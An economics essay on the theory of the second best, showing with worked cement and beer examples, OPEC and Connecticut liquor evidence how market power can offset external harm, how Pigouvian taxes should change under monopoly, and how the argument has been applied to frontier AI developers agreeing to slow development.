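# Monopoly, Cartels and External Harm: The Second-Best Argument and Frontier AI

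## External harm, market power and the theory of the second best

Economists usually object to monopolies and cartels because they charge more and sell less than competing sellers would. The second-best argument applies to products that harm people who neither buy nor sell them. Selling less of such a product also reduces the harm, so the higher price can leave society as a whole better off, even though buyers lose.

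Antitrust law restrains mergers and collusion among rivals. In *Antitrust beyond Competition*, Hammer (2000) imagined two companies whose factories pollute the air. They merge, and as the only seller left they raise the price. Customers buy less, so the factories run less and the air gets cleaner. Pollution would fall for the same reason if the two companies instead formed a cartel, a group of rival sellers who agree to limit output or raise prices. The benefit of cleaner air may or may not outweigh the harm to customers from the higher price.

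Oil is a real example. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a cartel of governments that holds back production to keep the price up, and people burn less oil as a result. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024) estimate that since 1970 the climate benefit of market power in oil has exceeded the economic losses it caused. They credit the economist James Buchanan with first noticing this possibility in 1969, and open with a line often attributed to Milton Friedman, that the monopolist is "the environmentalist's best friend". They add that they are not advocating OPEC's existence.

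### Why competing firms make too much of a harmful good

An external harm, which economists call a negative externality, is a cost of making or using a product that falls on people who neither buy nor sell it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. Hammer also uses the example of cigarettes, which harm bystanders through second-hand smoke and taxpayers through the public insurance that pays for some smokers' illnesses.

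Competition pushes a product's price down to the cost of making one more unit, because any seller who asks for more loses the customer to a rival. But the price reflects only the costs that the seller pays. Suppose a bag of cement costs $8 to make, and the dust from making it does $3 of damage to people downwind. A builder who values the bag at $9 will buy it for $8. The builder and seller together are $1 better off and the neighbours are $3 worse off, a net loss of $2. Because the $8 price is too low to cover the damage, a competitive market produces too much cement, including every bag worth more than $8 to its buyer but less than the full cost of $11.

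Economists compare outcomes by their total surplus, measured in money, which is buyers' gains plus sellers' profits plus any tax revenue, minus external harm. A buyer's gain is the most the buyer would have paid minus the price. Deadweight loss is the total surplus lost because output is above or below its best level. The $2 lost on the builder's bag is a small part of it.

This way of counting, and everything built on it, depends on the judgement that transfers from buyers to sellers are neutral. When a price rises, the extra money that remaining customers pay cancels out of the sum because the seller gains what they lose. Hammer notes that the legal scholar Robert Lande would instead have antitrust law protect buyers from such transfers. On Lande's standard, a cartel that raised prices could not defend itself by pointing to cleaner air.

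The standard remedy for external harm is a Pigouvian tax, a tax on each unit equal to the external harm that the unit causes. It is named after Arthur Cecil Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) gave the problem its most influential treatment. With a tax of $3 a bag, cement sells for $11, and the builder who values a bag at $9 doesn't buy it. The best amount of a harmful good is usually more than zero, because some buyers value it at more than its total cost, including the external harm. A builder who values a bag at $15, for example, still buys it, and should.

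For a while economists doubted that external effects mattered much. Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail*, recounts that in the 1950s Tibor Scitovsky thought examples "few and exceptional", and that Francis Bator could find just one in the literature, a beekeeper who gets more honey when the neighbour plants more apple trees. That example is a benefit rather than a harm. Buchanan was already writing about crowded highways, where each additional driver slows the others, and he wanted the price of using a road to reflect that delay.

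Then Ronald Coase in 1960, and Buchanan with Craig Stubblebine in 1962, challenged the assumption that only the state could correct external harms. Under some conditions, the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it can reach a bargain themselves. Critics found Coase's assumptions about the cost of bargaining unrealistic. A factory might reach an agreement with one neighbour, but it is hard to see how it could do so with a whole city. The second-best argument applies where no tax, rule or private bargain has dealt with the harm.

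### Why a monopolist makes too little of an ordinary good

In a version of the example without dust, cement harms nobody, and a single company sells it at one price to all customers. The company sells 90 bags at $12.50 each, and to sell a 91st it would have to lower the price to $12.45. It would receive $12.45 for the extra bag but lose five cents on each of the other 90, or $4.50 in all. The extra bag would therefore add $7.95 to revenue and $8 to costs, so the company does not make it, even though a customer would have paid $12.45 for it. The deadweight loss of monopoly is the total amount by which buyers' valuations exceed the $8 cost, across all the bags worth more than $8 to buyers that the company never makes. A cartel whose members keep their agreement behaves in the same way.

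The markup, here $4.50, is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. To a customer, a markup works like a tax, since both raise the price above cost and reduce sales. The seller keeps the markup and the treasury keeps the tax, but total surplus doesn't depend on who receives the money.

Competition produces too much of a harmful good, and monopoly produces too little of an ordinary one. When a monopoly sells a harmful good, these errors push output in opposite directions, so the markup could partly replace the missing tax. In the cement example, the $4.50 markup exceeds the $3 of damage from dust, so the monopolist sells less than the best amount even accounting for the dust. Hammer points out that overcorrecting in this way can still be better than competition if the overshoot is not too large.

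### The theorem of Lipsey and Lancaster

The cement example illustrates a general result. Economists had proved that if every market is competitive, the economy is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The proof requires many conditions, including that sellers act independently, buyers know prices and qualities, and there are no external harms. If one of these conditions fails, the prescription is to repair it. The theory of the second best deals with cases where nobody can.

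In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one of the conditions for an ideal outcome cannot be met, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The second best is the best outcome available when one distortion in the economy cannot be removed, and it may require breaking rules that would be right in an undistorted economy.

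Gradoz (2025) illustrates the theory with a recipe in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. Someone who wants to bake a chocolate cake but has no chocolate would do better to bake something else, or go to the bakery, than to follow the rest of the recipe.

Lancaster's own illustration was an economy with three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that cannot be regulated, and a monopoly whose price the government sets. Under the ordinary rule, the government would set that price equal to the cost of producing one more unit. Lancaster showed that the best price is generally higher. When the two monopolised goods compete for the same customers, this is because a price at cost would draw people away from the unregulated monopoly's product, which they already buy too little of.

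Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, gives an illustration from trade. A small country makes one good, imports two others, and has a tariff on the first import that it cannot remove. Without distortions, the best tariff on the second import would be zero. With the first tariff in place, the best policy depends on how people consume the goods. If they consume the second import together with the home-made good, the best tariff on it is higher than the existing one. If it is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff lies between zero and the existing one. If people consume the two imports together, the country should subsidise the second. Both the size of the best tariff and whether it should be a subsidy instead therefore depend on consumers' habits, which cannot be deduced from a general principle.

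Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had both made the observation earlier, and the phrase "second best" comes from a 1955 book by James Meade. Lipsey and Lancaster, then young economists in London, contributed the insight that scattered findings about tariffs, taxes and public enterprises were all instances of one theorem.

In the polluting industry, the condition that cannot be met is that the price covers the harm to outsiders. Competition meets a different condition, that the price equals the seller's own cost. When the first condition fails, meeting the second is no longer guaranteed to be beneficial.

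### What the theorem leaves open

Lipsey and Lancaster's "negative corollary" is that an economy that meets more of the optimum conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets fewer, or even likely to be. This removes the automatic presumption in favour of competition without creating one in favour of monopoly. Anyone who cites the theorem to defend a particular cartel has therefore shown only that the cartel's merits are an open question.

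A markup exactly offsets an external harm only by luck. The size of the markup depends on how easily customers can do without the product or buy it elsewhere, while the size of the harm depends on things like what a factory emits and who lives downwind. Market power can also make each unit dirtier on average. When OPEC holds back output, producers outside the cartel pump more, and Asker and colleagues found that their oil tends to take more energy to extract and refine. The researchers had to measure both effects to learn that the fall in total consumption mattered far more than the dirtier production.

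The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policy makers who cannot tell which direction to move in should stick to the ideal rules. If losses grow faster the further policy is from the best point, a step in an unknown direction risks a larger loss than the gain it might bring. Lipsey replied in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* that the same reasoning applies from any starting point, so it is an argument for leaving things as they are. Even that argument fails if losses eventually level off.

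An untaxed polluting industry is an easier case than the one they were disputing, because its output is known to be too high. If the price rises slightly above the competitive level, the first few bags of cement to go unsold are ones that buyers valued at barely more than $8, and each unsold bag spares the neighbours $3 of damage. The slight rise is therefore a gain, at least if we consider this market alone and the remaining bags are no dirtier than before. But a monopolist has no reason to stop at a slight rise.

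The qualification "at least in that market alone" matters because customers who give up cement may switch to something worse. Hammer accepts that nobody could trace such effects through the entire economy. He proposes that courts weigh only distortions within a single market, defined broadly enough to include the strongest connections. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay from the *Cato Journal*, dismisses the whole approach as fit for blackboard demonstrations but useless for public questions. The oil study is a fair answer to that objection, but it relies on cost data for nearly every oil field in the world since 1970, and few industries have comparable data.

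A more practical objection is that policy should target the harm itself. Paul Krugman, quoted on the economics blog Uneasy Money, writes that it is always better to address a distortion directly where possible, because second-best policies tend to have unwanted side effects. Hammer concedes that a tax or regulation would probably deal with pollution better than a monopoly would. The argument for market power is strongest where governments cannot or will not act.

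### Why the question has reached AI

In 2026 some people came to think that artificial intelligence was such a place. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The worst dangers these companies describe, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems, would fall largely on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary (Fortune 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and called for pacing, which means limiting AI capabilities to what safety work can support.

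The heads of three rival developers publicly agreed on the same day, and within a week paying subscribers had sued all four companies. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to a pact that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". In cement, producing more slowly than a competitive market would can be an improvement, because each bag produced adds to the harm. It is much less clear what the corresponding unit would be in AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that the risk depends heavily on how developers build and test their systems. A developer could sell fewer subscriptions without changing how it builds or tests them.

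## How a monopolist's cut in output can offset external harm

The markup in the cement example was larger than the damage from dust, so the monopolist cut output too far. Whether society was still better off than under competition depends on the total surplus in each case. In *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, Hemel (2017) compared the two using a simple numerical example about beer, as part of asking whether governments should sometimes let makers of harmful goods merge. Asch and Seneca (1976) had already applied similar second-best reasoning to a real industry, car making, in *Monopoly and external costs*.

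### One seller or many

Each beer costs $2 to make. The keenest buyer would pay almost $10, and buyers' valuations fall steadily by $1 for each further beer, so when the industry sells q beers the price is 10 − q dollars. (If each "beer" stands for a million bottles, fractions of a beer make sense too.)

Competing sellers push the price down to the $2 cost, and people buy 8 beers. Their gains range from $8 for the buyer who values a beer most to nothing for the last buyer, an average of $4 a beer, or $32 in total. Sellers make no profit.

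A monopolist would make a profit of $15 by selling 3 beers at $7, $16 by selling 4 at $6, and $15 by selling 5 at $5. It therefore sells 4 beers, at a markup of $4 each. Buyers now gain only $8, which together with the $16 profit makes $24. If beer harmed nobody, the monopoly would cost society the $8 difference between this total and the total under competition.

Now suppose each beer causes x dollars of external harm, for example through drunk-driving crashes or medical bills that public insurance pays. Total surplus is 32 − 8x under competition and 24 − 4x under monopoly. The best output is 8 − x, because the buyer of the last beer then values it at its full cost, 2 + x.

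| Harm per beer | Best output | Total surplus at best output | Total surplus under competition (8 beers) | Total surplus under monopoly (4 beers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8 | $32 | $32 | $24 |
| $2 | 6 | $18 | $16 | $16 |
| $4 | 4 | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| $6 | 2 | $2 | −$16 | $0 |
| $8 | 0 | $0 | −$32 | −$8 |

In Hemel's main case, each beer causes $4 of external harm. Under competition, the total harm cancels buyers' entire gain, while a monopolist happens to sell the socially best number of beers, 4, at $6 each. A Pigouvian tax of $4 per beer on competing sellers would lead to the same sales and price, and would raise $16, equal to the monopolist's profit.

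Hemel admits that the example is "jerry-rigged" to produce this match, but the loss is small even when the match is slightly inexact. If the harm is $5 per beer, the monopolist sells one beer too many and the deadweight loss is 50 cents, compared with $12.50 under competition. If the harm is $3, the monopolist sells one too few and the loss is again 50 cents, compared with $4.50 under competition.

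### The half-markup rule

Society is equally well off under monopoly and competition when each beer does $2 of harm to outsiders. Moving from competition to monopoly cuts output by 4 beers, which buyers valued at between $2 and $6 each. A beer costs $2 to make, so each lost beer would have added an average of $2 to the surplus of buyers and sellers. Each lost beer also spares outsiders x dollars of harm, so society gains from the move if x is more than $2.

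The same reasoning works for any straight-line demand curve. When the price rises from cost to cost plus a markup m, the lost sales would have been worth, on average, m/2 more to buyers than they cost to produce. If each unit causes external harm x, total surplus changes by the number of lost sales times (x − m/2). Total surplus is therefore higher under monopoly than under competition when the harm per unit exceeds half the monopoly markup.

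In the cement example, the dust did $3 of damage per bag, which is more than half the $4.50 markup, so the monopoly is better than competition even though it cuts output too far. If each extra bag lowers the price by five cents, competing firms would sell 180 bags and the monopolist would sell 90, while the best amount is 120. The deadweight loss is $90 under competition and $22.50 under monopoly.

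The derivation applies to any markup, not only a monopolist's. Any markup smaller than twice the harm is better than no markup, and the best markup equals the harm. Hemel cites an estimate that a drink of beer does about 85 cents of external harm in 2016 dollars. With straight-line demand and no beer tax, any markup below $1.70 a drink would be better than none. An existing tax lowers that limit by twice the amount of the tax, because it has already removed the drinks that buyers valued least. A tax of 10 cents would lower the limit to $1.50.

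Real demand is rarely a straight line, and the fraction changes with its shape. Suppose that doubling the price of a product always cuts sales to a quarter, that each unit costs $2, and that competing firms sell 16 units. A monopolist would charge $4 and sell 4. The 12 lost units were worth only $8 more in total than they cost, or 67 cents each on average, because most of their buyers would have paid little more than $2. The cut in output is then a net gain if the harm per unit exceeds a third of the $2 markup. If demand bends the other way, so that most of the lost buyers valued the product well above its cost, the threshold is more than half the markup.

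### How many sellers would be best

Most industries have neither a single seller nor so many that price equals cost. In the usual model of these industries, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. An extra sale lowers the price every firm receives, but a firm counts only the loss on its own sales. Several firms together therefore sell more than a monopolist would.

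In the beer market, selling an extra beer earns a firm the markup but costs it $1 on each beer it already sells. The firm stops expanding when the number of beers it sells equals the markup in dollars. If n firms sell Q beers in total, the markup is 8 − Q, so Q = n(8 − Q). Total output is therefore 8n/(n + 1), and the markup is 8/(n + 1). Two firms sell about 5.3 beers between them, three sell 6, and nine sell 7.2.

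The best markup equals the harm. Setting 8/(n + 1) equal to x gives the best number of firms:

n = 8/x − 1

When the harm is $2, the best number of firms is three. Total surplus is then $18, which is $2 more than under either monopoly or full competition, the two that tie in the table. The best number is seven when the harm is $1 and one when it is $4. At $3 the formula gives one and two-thirds, and the best whole number is two. Above $4 it gives less than one firm, so monopoly is the best that reducing the number of sellers can achieve.

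Hemel's proposal, "Pigouvian concentration," depends on this range of possibilities. It would let makers of harmful goods gain market power so that output falls toward the level a Pigouvian tax would produce. An antitrust authority could allow some mergers but stop short of monopoly, perhaps by making the merging firms sell some of their brands. It has no similar way to push output below what a monopolist would choose, because that would take a tax or a limit on quantity.

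The formula treats the harm from each unit as fixed, but pollution often accumulates. *On the Optimal Number of Firms in the Commons* (Dragone, Lambertini and colleagues, 2012) models an industry whose pollution builds up while the environment gradually absorbs it. The paper compares the number of firms that would maximize the industry's profit with the number that would be best for society.

When firms choose quantities in a large enough market, the most profitable number of firms is too high if the environment absorbs pollution slowly and too low if it absorbs pollution quickly. When firms set prices instead, the most profitable number is too low, at least if absorption is fast enough for the industry to do more good than harm. The firms in the model ignore pollution, so an industry that arranged its own mergers would have no reason to stop at the right number.

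### Why the markup and the harm rarely match

The harm x does not appear anywhere in the monopolist's calculation. It sells 4 beers whether each one does $1 of damage or $100.

Suppose that people come to like beer more, so that the buyer who values it most would pay $18 instead of $10, while each beer still costs $2 to make and does $4 of harm. The monopolist now sells 8 beers at $10 each. Competing firms would sell 16, and the best output is 12. Total surplus is $64 under either monopoly or competition. Before the change, the monopolist produced the best output, but the rise in demand alone has made monopoly no better than competition.

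For very harmful products, the monopolist's cut in output is far too small. With straight-line demand and a constant cost per unit, a monopolist sells half the competitive output, however dangerous the product is. At $8 of harm per beer, no beer is worth making, yet the monopolist still sells 4, leaving society $8 worse off than if nobody sold beer. At $20 of harm, total surplus is −$128 under competition and −$56 under monopoly. Monopoly's advantage over competition has grown to $72, but a ban would be better than either, as it is whenever the harm exceeds $6 per beer.

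*The Cost of Curbing Externalities with Market Power* (Conlon and Rao, 2024) examines liquor markups under a Connecticut law known as post-and-hold. Wholesalers must post their prices with a regulator and keep them for 30 days. Before the prices take effect, each wholesaler has a few days to see its rivals' prices and match the lowest, but may not undercut it. Because rivals can match any price cut, cutting prices wins no customers. Wholesalers therefore do best by first posting the price a monopolist would charge, even when several of them sell the same bottle.

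Neighbouring Massachusetts stopped enforcing a similar law in 1998. Comparing retail prices in the two states in 2013, Conlon and Rao found that vodka cost more in Connecticut by:

- $1.45 a litre for discount brands, which sell for about $10 a litre
- $2.18 for mid-priced brands, at about $20
- $3.64 for premium brands, at about $40

Taxes account for only 35 cents of each gap. Most spirits have about the same alcohol content, so if markups were in proportion to the harm, they would be about the same per litre on every brand. Actual markups are highest on premium brands, whose buyers are the least sensitive to price.

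Some of those buyers switch to cheaper vodka. They enjoy it less but drink about as much alcohol, so the markup makes them worse off and does very little to reduce the harm to outsiders. Buyers of cheap brands are the most likely to buy nothing when the price rises, but those brands have the lowest markups. Conlon and Rao estimate that a simple tax could keep total alcohol consumption the same while increasing buyers' gains by more than 11%. They assume that wholesalers would compete fully without the law, but allowing for $1 or $2 a litre in extra distribution costs made little difference to the result.

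In Hemel's example everybody drinks the same beer, so a markup can only change how much they drink. In a market with many brands, a markup also changes which ones people choose, and the half-markup rule leaves out the resulting loss.

### When the seller can charge each buyer a different price

A monopolist holds back output because selling one more beer means lowering the price of all the others. If it could charge each buyer a separate price, it would have no reason to hold back. It would sell the first beer for nearly $10, the next for about a dollar less, and so on down to the buyer who would pay only $2. It would sell 8 beers, as many as competing firms would, so the external harm and the total surplus of 32 − 8x would also be the same. The seller would get all the gains from trade.

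Economists call this perfect price discrimination, and few sellers come close to it. Hemel's closest example is a lawyer who patents a new way of avoiding tax and charges each client a share of the tax saved. Every client who would have bought the scheme in a competitive market still buys it, and other taxpayers cover the loss. Brewers separate their customers much more crudely. Hemel found one company selling two wheat beers in the same Chicago shop, one at $14 a twelve-pack and the other at $11, and suspects that it has two brands mainly to charge customers according to what they will pay.

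Sorting buyers by what they will pay raises a monopolist's output, even if the sorting is crude. Suppose that the beer monopolist can set two prices and can stop buyers who would pay the higher price from paying the lower one. Its most profitable prices are $7.33 and $4.67, and it sells about 5.3 beers, as many as two competing firms would. With three prices it sells 6, as many as three firms would. In this example, a monopolist with k prices sells as much as k competing firms.

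If the harm is $4 a beer, charging a second price lowers total surplus from $8 to $7.11, because the single-price monopolist was already selling the right amount. If the harm is $2, charging a second price raises total surplus from $16 to $17.78, because the single-price monopolist was selling too little. Price discrimination therefore weakens the case for market power more when the product is more harmful.

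When customers pay different prices, the effect of a cut in output also depends on which customers buy less. A lost sale at $7.33 costs society $5.33 in gains to the buyer and seller, and a lost sale at $4.67 costs half as much. In *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination*, Chen and Karney (2025) derive a formula for energy markets that counts these losses separately for each group of customers and adds the effect of the change in pollution. They find conditions under which a shift in sales between the groups offsets part of the loss from lower output.

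### When buyers switch to another harmful product

A drinker who finds beer too expensive may buy spirits instead, and a power company may replace oil with coal. Some of the harm avoided in one market then occurs in another.

The half-markup rule can allow for buyers switching to another harmful good. Suppose each beer does $4 of harm to outsiders, and buyers drink one glass of spirits for every two beers they give up. Spirits sell at cost, and each glass does $5 of harm. Each beer given up then prevents $4 of harm but adds $2.50, a net reduction of $1.50. This is less than $2, half the beer monopolist's markup, so the monopoly is now worse than competition. If a glass of spirits did only $3 of harm, the net reduction would be $2.50 and the monopoly would still be better.

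Taxes and markups on spirits count in the monopoly's favour because drinkers pay them but they are not a cost to society. With a $2 tax on each glass, $5 of harm per glass should count as $3.

The evidence Hemel cites on alcohol is fairly reassuring. Studies tend to find that when beer becomes more expensive, some people switch to wine or spirits, but total alcohol consumption still falls.

Hemel also points out that US authorities have been keeping the substitutes cheap. In 2001 the Federal Trade Commission made the drinks company Diageo give up Malibu rum before it could share in buying a rival's spirits business, and in 2004 the commission challenged a merger between two coal producers. If the authorities relaxed enforcement for spirits and coal as well as for beer and oil, buyers would have fewer cheap alternatives. But that is an argument for relaxing enforcement across whole groups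 of industries, not for allowing one beer merger or oil cartel while spirits and coal stay cheap.

### Other markets and small steps

Spirits are only the closest of many markets related to beer. People who give up beer may spend the money on cinema tickets or petrol, and each of those products has its own taxes, markups and external harms. Under second-best theory, any of these could change the conclusion about beer. Hammer quotes the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who thought such problems might be "so overwhelming and so hypothetical" that policy makers do well to avoid them. Hammer would have courts look at one market at a time and would leave effects that cross between markets to Congress.

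Another answer is that a small cut from a large excess is usually safe, as it was with the first few unsold bags of cement. Suppose again that each beer does $4 of harm and that competing firms sell 8. The deadweight loss is $8. It falls to $4.50 at 7 beers, $2 at 6, 50 cents at 5, and nothing at 4. Removing the first beer therefore gains society $3.50, while removing the fourth gains only 50 cents. Hemel argues that an authority can do most of the good by getting output roughly right. Lipsey, though generally sceptical of simple rules, agrees that a policy maker who knows only the right direction is sure to gain from a small enough move.

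When a merger raises the markup, the sales it eliminates are those that buyers valued above cost by an amount between the old markup and the new one. With straight-line demand, the merger helps if the average of the two markups is less than the external harm per unit, after allowing for what buyers switch to. The half-markup rule is the special case in which the old markup is zero.

An authority needs a figure that the net harm is very unlikely to fall below, but it doesn't have to trace effects through the entire economy to find one. Remote markets matter only if they could plausibly push the harm under that figure. If it is unclear whether the substitute is more harmful than the original product, the authority doesn't know which direction to move output, and even a small step could increase the harm.

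Mergers also differ in how much they raise the markup. In the beer market, going from ten sellers to nine raises it from 73 to 80 cents, while going from two to one raises it from $2.67 to $4. An authority confident only that each beer does at least $1 of net harm could approve mergers until seven sellers remained. If those seven then formed a cartel, the markup would jump from $1 to $4, and society would gain only if each beer did more than $2.50 of harm.

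## Taxes and safety rules when the seller has market power

When many firms sell beer and each beer does $4 of harm, a $4 tax on each beer solves the problem. Under Pigou's rule, the tax should equal the harm however few firms are in the industry. In his 1969 article "External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure", James Buchanan argued that if the seller is a monopolist, a tax equal to the full harm can leave society worse off than no tax.

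### Buchanan's objection to a full tax

The untaxed beer monopolist sells 4 beers at $6 each, which already maximizes total surplus when each beer does $4 of harm to outsiders. A tax of $4 per beer raises its cost per beer from $2 to $6, and it maximizes its profit by selling 2 beers at $8. Buyers gain $2, the monopolist makes $4 and the treasury collects $8, while outsiders suffer $8 of harm. Total surplus is $6, down from $8 without the tax.

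Buyers valued the 2 lost beers at an average of $7 each, $5 more than they cost to make. Losing each beer spared outsiders $4 of harm, so society lost an average of $1 per beer.

*Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2013) reports Buchanan's conclusion that governments should charge polluters for the full harm only in "situations of competition". Buchanan was criticising a rule for setting taxes, and his argument concerns what tax to add when an industry already has market power. It gives no reason to create a monopoly where a government could tax competing firms instead.

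Other economists were discussing the point at the time. *A Survey of the Economic Theory of Pollution* (Bolwig 1971) notes that Wellisz had made a similar argument in 1964.

Asch and Seneca found that a full tax on a monopolist sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. According to a follow-up article, *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets*, which it does depends on how large the harm is relative to the monopolist's markup. In the beer market, the full tax raises total surplus once each beer does more than about $5.33 of damage. At $6 of damage, it raises total surplus from zero to $1.50.

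### The corrected tax

Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly*, showed that the best tax on a monopolist is the harm minus a term for its markup.

In the beer market, the best output is 8 − x when each beer does x dollars of harm. At that output, selling one more beer would cost the monopolist 8 − x dollars, because it would have to take a dollar less for each of the others. This already discourages the monopolist from selling more, so the tax needs to supply only the rest of the discouragement:

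best tax = x − (8 − x) = 2x − 8

| Harm per beer | Total surplus, no tax | Total surplus, tax equal to harm | Best tax | Total surplus, best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $16 | $13.50 | −$4 | $18 |
| $4 | $8 | $6 | $0 | $8 |
| $6 | $0 | $1.50 | $4 | $2 |
| $8 | −$8 | $0 | $8 | $0 |

When each beer causes $2 of harm, the best tax is negative, a subsidy of $4 a beer. The monopolist then sells 6 beers instead of 4, and total surplus rises by $2. But the subsidy costs taxpayers $24 and raises the monopolist's profit from $16 to $36. Few governments would want to defend subsidizing a monopolist to sell more of a harmful product.

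The correction shrinks as the number of sellers grows. With n identical firms choosing how much to sell, the best tax in the beer market is x − (8 − x)/n, where x is the harm per beer in dollars. When each beer does $4 of harm, the best tax is $0 with one seller, $2 with two, $3 with four and $3.60 with ten. If a regulator ignores the correction and charges the full $4, total surplus is lower than with no tax when there is one seller, the same when there are two, and higher when there are three or more.

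That pattern fits Oates and Strassmann's 1984 reply to Buchanan, in which they argued that in practice the gains from a Pigouvian tax would probably far exceed any losses from weak competition. A regulator also has reason not to cut the tax too readily when firms' costs differ. The best tax can then exceed the harm, because a higher tax shifts sales from high-cost firms to low-cost ones.

Barnett's general formula allows for firms that can reduce pollution without reducing output. To find the best tax, it multiplies the markup by the output lost for each unit of pollution avoided, then subtracts the result from the harm. If firms respond to a tax mainly by fitting filters, they lose little output, and the best tax is close to the full harm. The amount subtracted is largest when firms can reduce pollution only by producing less.

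The makers of the filters may have market power too. *The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry* finds that the best tax depends on the relative market power of the polluters and the firms that sell them clean-up equipment. A markup on filters leads polluters to buy too few, which is a reason for a higher tax.

### Carbon permits in the cement industry

The cement industry is a good test of Buchanan's argument because making cement releases a lot of carbon dioxide, and few firms make it in any one part of the United States. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016) examined what would happen if the government charged these firms for their emissions.

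They estimated a model of the industry from 25 years of data. Each region is a separate market, in which firms decide whether to enter, how much capacity to build and when to close. In each period they also choose how much to sell, taking their rivals into account. Imports, which a US carbon charge would not cover, compete mainly with coastal firms.

The researchers then simulated four schemes, which Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* describes:

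- Firms buy all their permits at auction, which in this model has the same effect as a carbon tax.
- Firms receive a fixed number of free permits based on how much they produced in the past.
- Firms receive free permits in proportion to how much they go on producing.
- Firms buy permits at auction, and importers pay a tax on the carbon content of their cement.

In the first set of simulations, the price of a permit equalled the assumed harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. All four schemes made society worse off when that harm was below $40 a ton. The auction caused the largest loss, $18 billion at $30 a ton. Free permits based on past production still caused large losses whenever the harm was below $60 a ton.

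Cement makers with market power were already selling too little relative to their own costs, and the carbon charge made them sell less. On the coasts, foreign producers also replaced much of the lost output with cement that was just as dirty. Economists call this leakage, and it has nothing to do with market power.

Comparing coastal and inland markets helps to separate the effect of market power from that of imports. When a ton of carbon dioxide does $45 of harm, the best carbon price under the auction is $15 inland and only $5 on the coasts. Since inland markets are largely sheltered from imports, market power must account for most of the $30 gap between the harm and the best price there. Adding the tax on imports raises the best coastal price to $25, which is higher than the inland price because coastal markets are more competitive.

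So in the inland markets, the markup has about two-thirds of the effect of a full carbon price. This strongly supports Buchanan, at least in an industry where emissions rise and fall with output. But it does not justify leaving cement's carbon emissions unpriced, because the best price is still above zero at $45 a ton. The study also leaves out soot, sulphur dioxide and the other local pollutants that cement plants emit, and counting them would raise the best charge.

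Giving firms permits in proportion to their output worked better than the plain auction. A firm still pays for each ton it emits, so it has a reason to pollute less per ton of cement. It also earns permits by producing, which offsets its incentive to hold back output. The scheme in effect combines a carbon tax with a production subsidy. As Fowlie and colleagues point out, economists have traditionally assumed that environmental regulators have no power to pay such subsidies. Free permits let regulators subsidize production without making a cash payment.

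The 2013 draft also shows why a carbon charge can do more damage over time than at first. When the researchers held each firm's capacity fixed, an auction at $21 a ton caused a negligible loss. When firms could shrink their plants or close them, the loss was more than $1 billion. Closures left fewer sellers, and those that remained had more power over the price.

### When sellers can make the product safer

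In the beer example so far, each beer does a fixed amount of harm, so the only way to reduce the total is to sell fewer beers. Many sellers can also reduce the harm from each unit. A factory can fit a filter, a bar can pay for its customers' taxis home, and an AI developer can spend more on safety testing.

Suppose this kind of care costs $1 a beer and cuts the harm from $4 to $1. It is worth having, since it prevents $3 of harm for every $1 spent. But drinkers don't benefit from it, so they won't pay extra. A competing seller that took care would have to charge $3 and lose all its customers to rivals charging $2.

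A monopolist has no such rivals, so its market power would let it pay for care and still make a profit of $12.25. But it makes $16 without care, so it doesn't take care either.

Now suppose the government requires every seller to take care. Competing firms sell 7 beers at $3 each. Buyers gain $24.50 and outsiders suffer $7 of harm, so total surplus is $17.50. A monopolist under the same rule sells 3.5 beers at $6.50 each. Buyers gain about $6.13, the monopolist makes $12.25 and outsiders suffer $3.50 of harm, so total surplus is about $14.88.

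Without the rule, monopoly came out $8 ahead of competition. With the rule, competition comes out ahead, because each beer does only $1 of harm and the monopolist's cut in output costs buyers and the seller more than it saves outsiders.

A tax on harm encourages sellers to take care only if careful sellers pay less. A flat tax of $4 on every beer doesn't do this, because sellers pay it whether or not they take care. A tax equal to the harm each beer does would be $4 on a beer from a careless seller and $1 on a beer from a careful one. A seller could then spend $1 per beer on taking care and save $3 in tax.

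| Policy | Total surplus, competition | Total surplus, monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8 |
| Flat tax of $4 a beer | $8 | $6 |
| Required care | $17.50 | $14.88 |
| Tax equal to each beer's actual harm | $18 | $13.50 |

Buchanan's result depends on the second row. The tax in the fourth row, which charges the monopolist for the full harm, leaves society $5.50 better off than no tax, because the monopolist changes how it makes beer as well as how much it sells.

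His objection still has some force, because total surplus is slightly higher under the rule than under the tax. The tax also charges the monopolist for the remaining $1 of harm, which makes it sell even less. A tax of just over a third of the actual harm would still make it take care, and total surplus would be about $14.44. As Barnett's formula implies, the best tax on the monopolist is lower than the harm, but it is no longer zero.

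The reversal also depends on how much care reduces the harm. A monopolist that has to take care charges a markup of $3.50, so by the half-markup rule, monopoly is better than competition only if the remaining harm exceeds $1.75 a beer. If a weak safety rule cut the harm only from $4 to $2, monopoly would still be better, with a total surplus of about $11.38 compared with $10.50 under competition.

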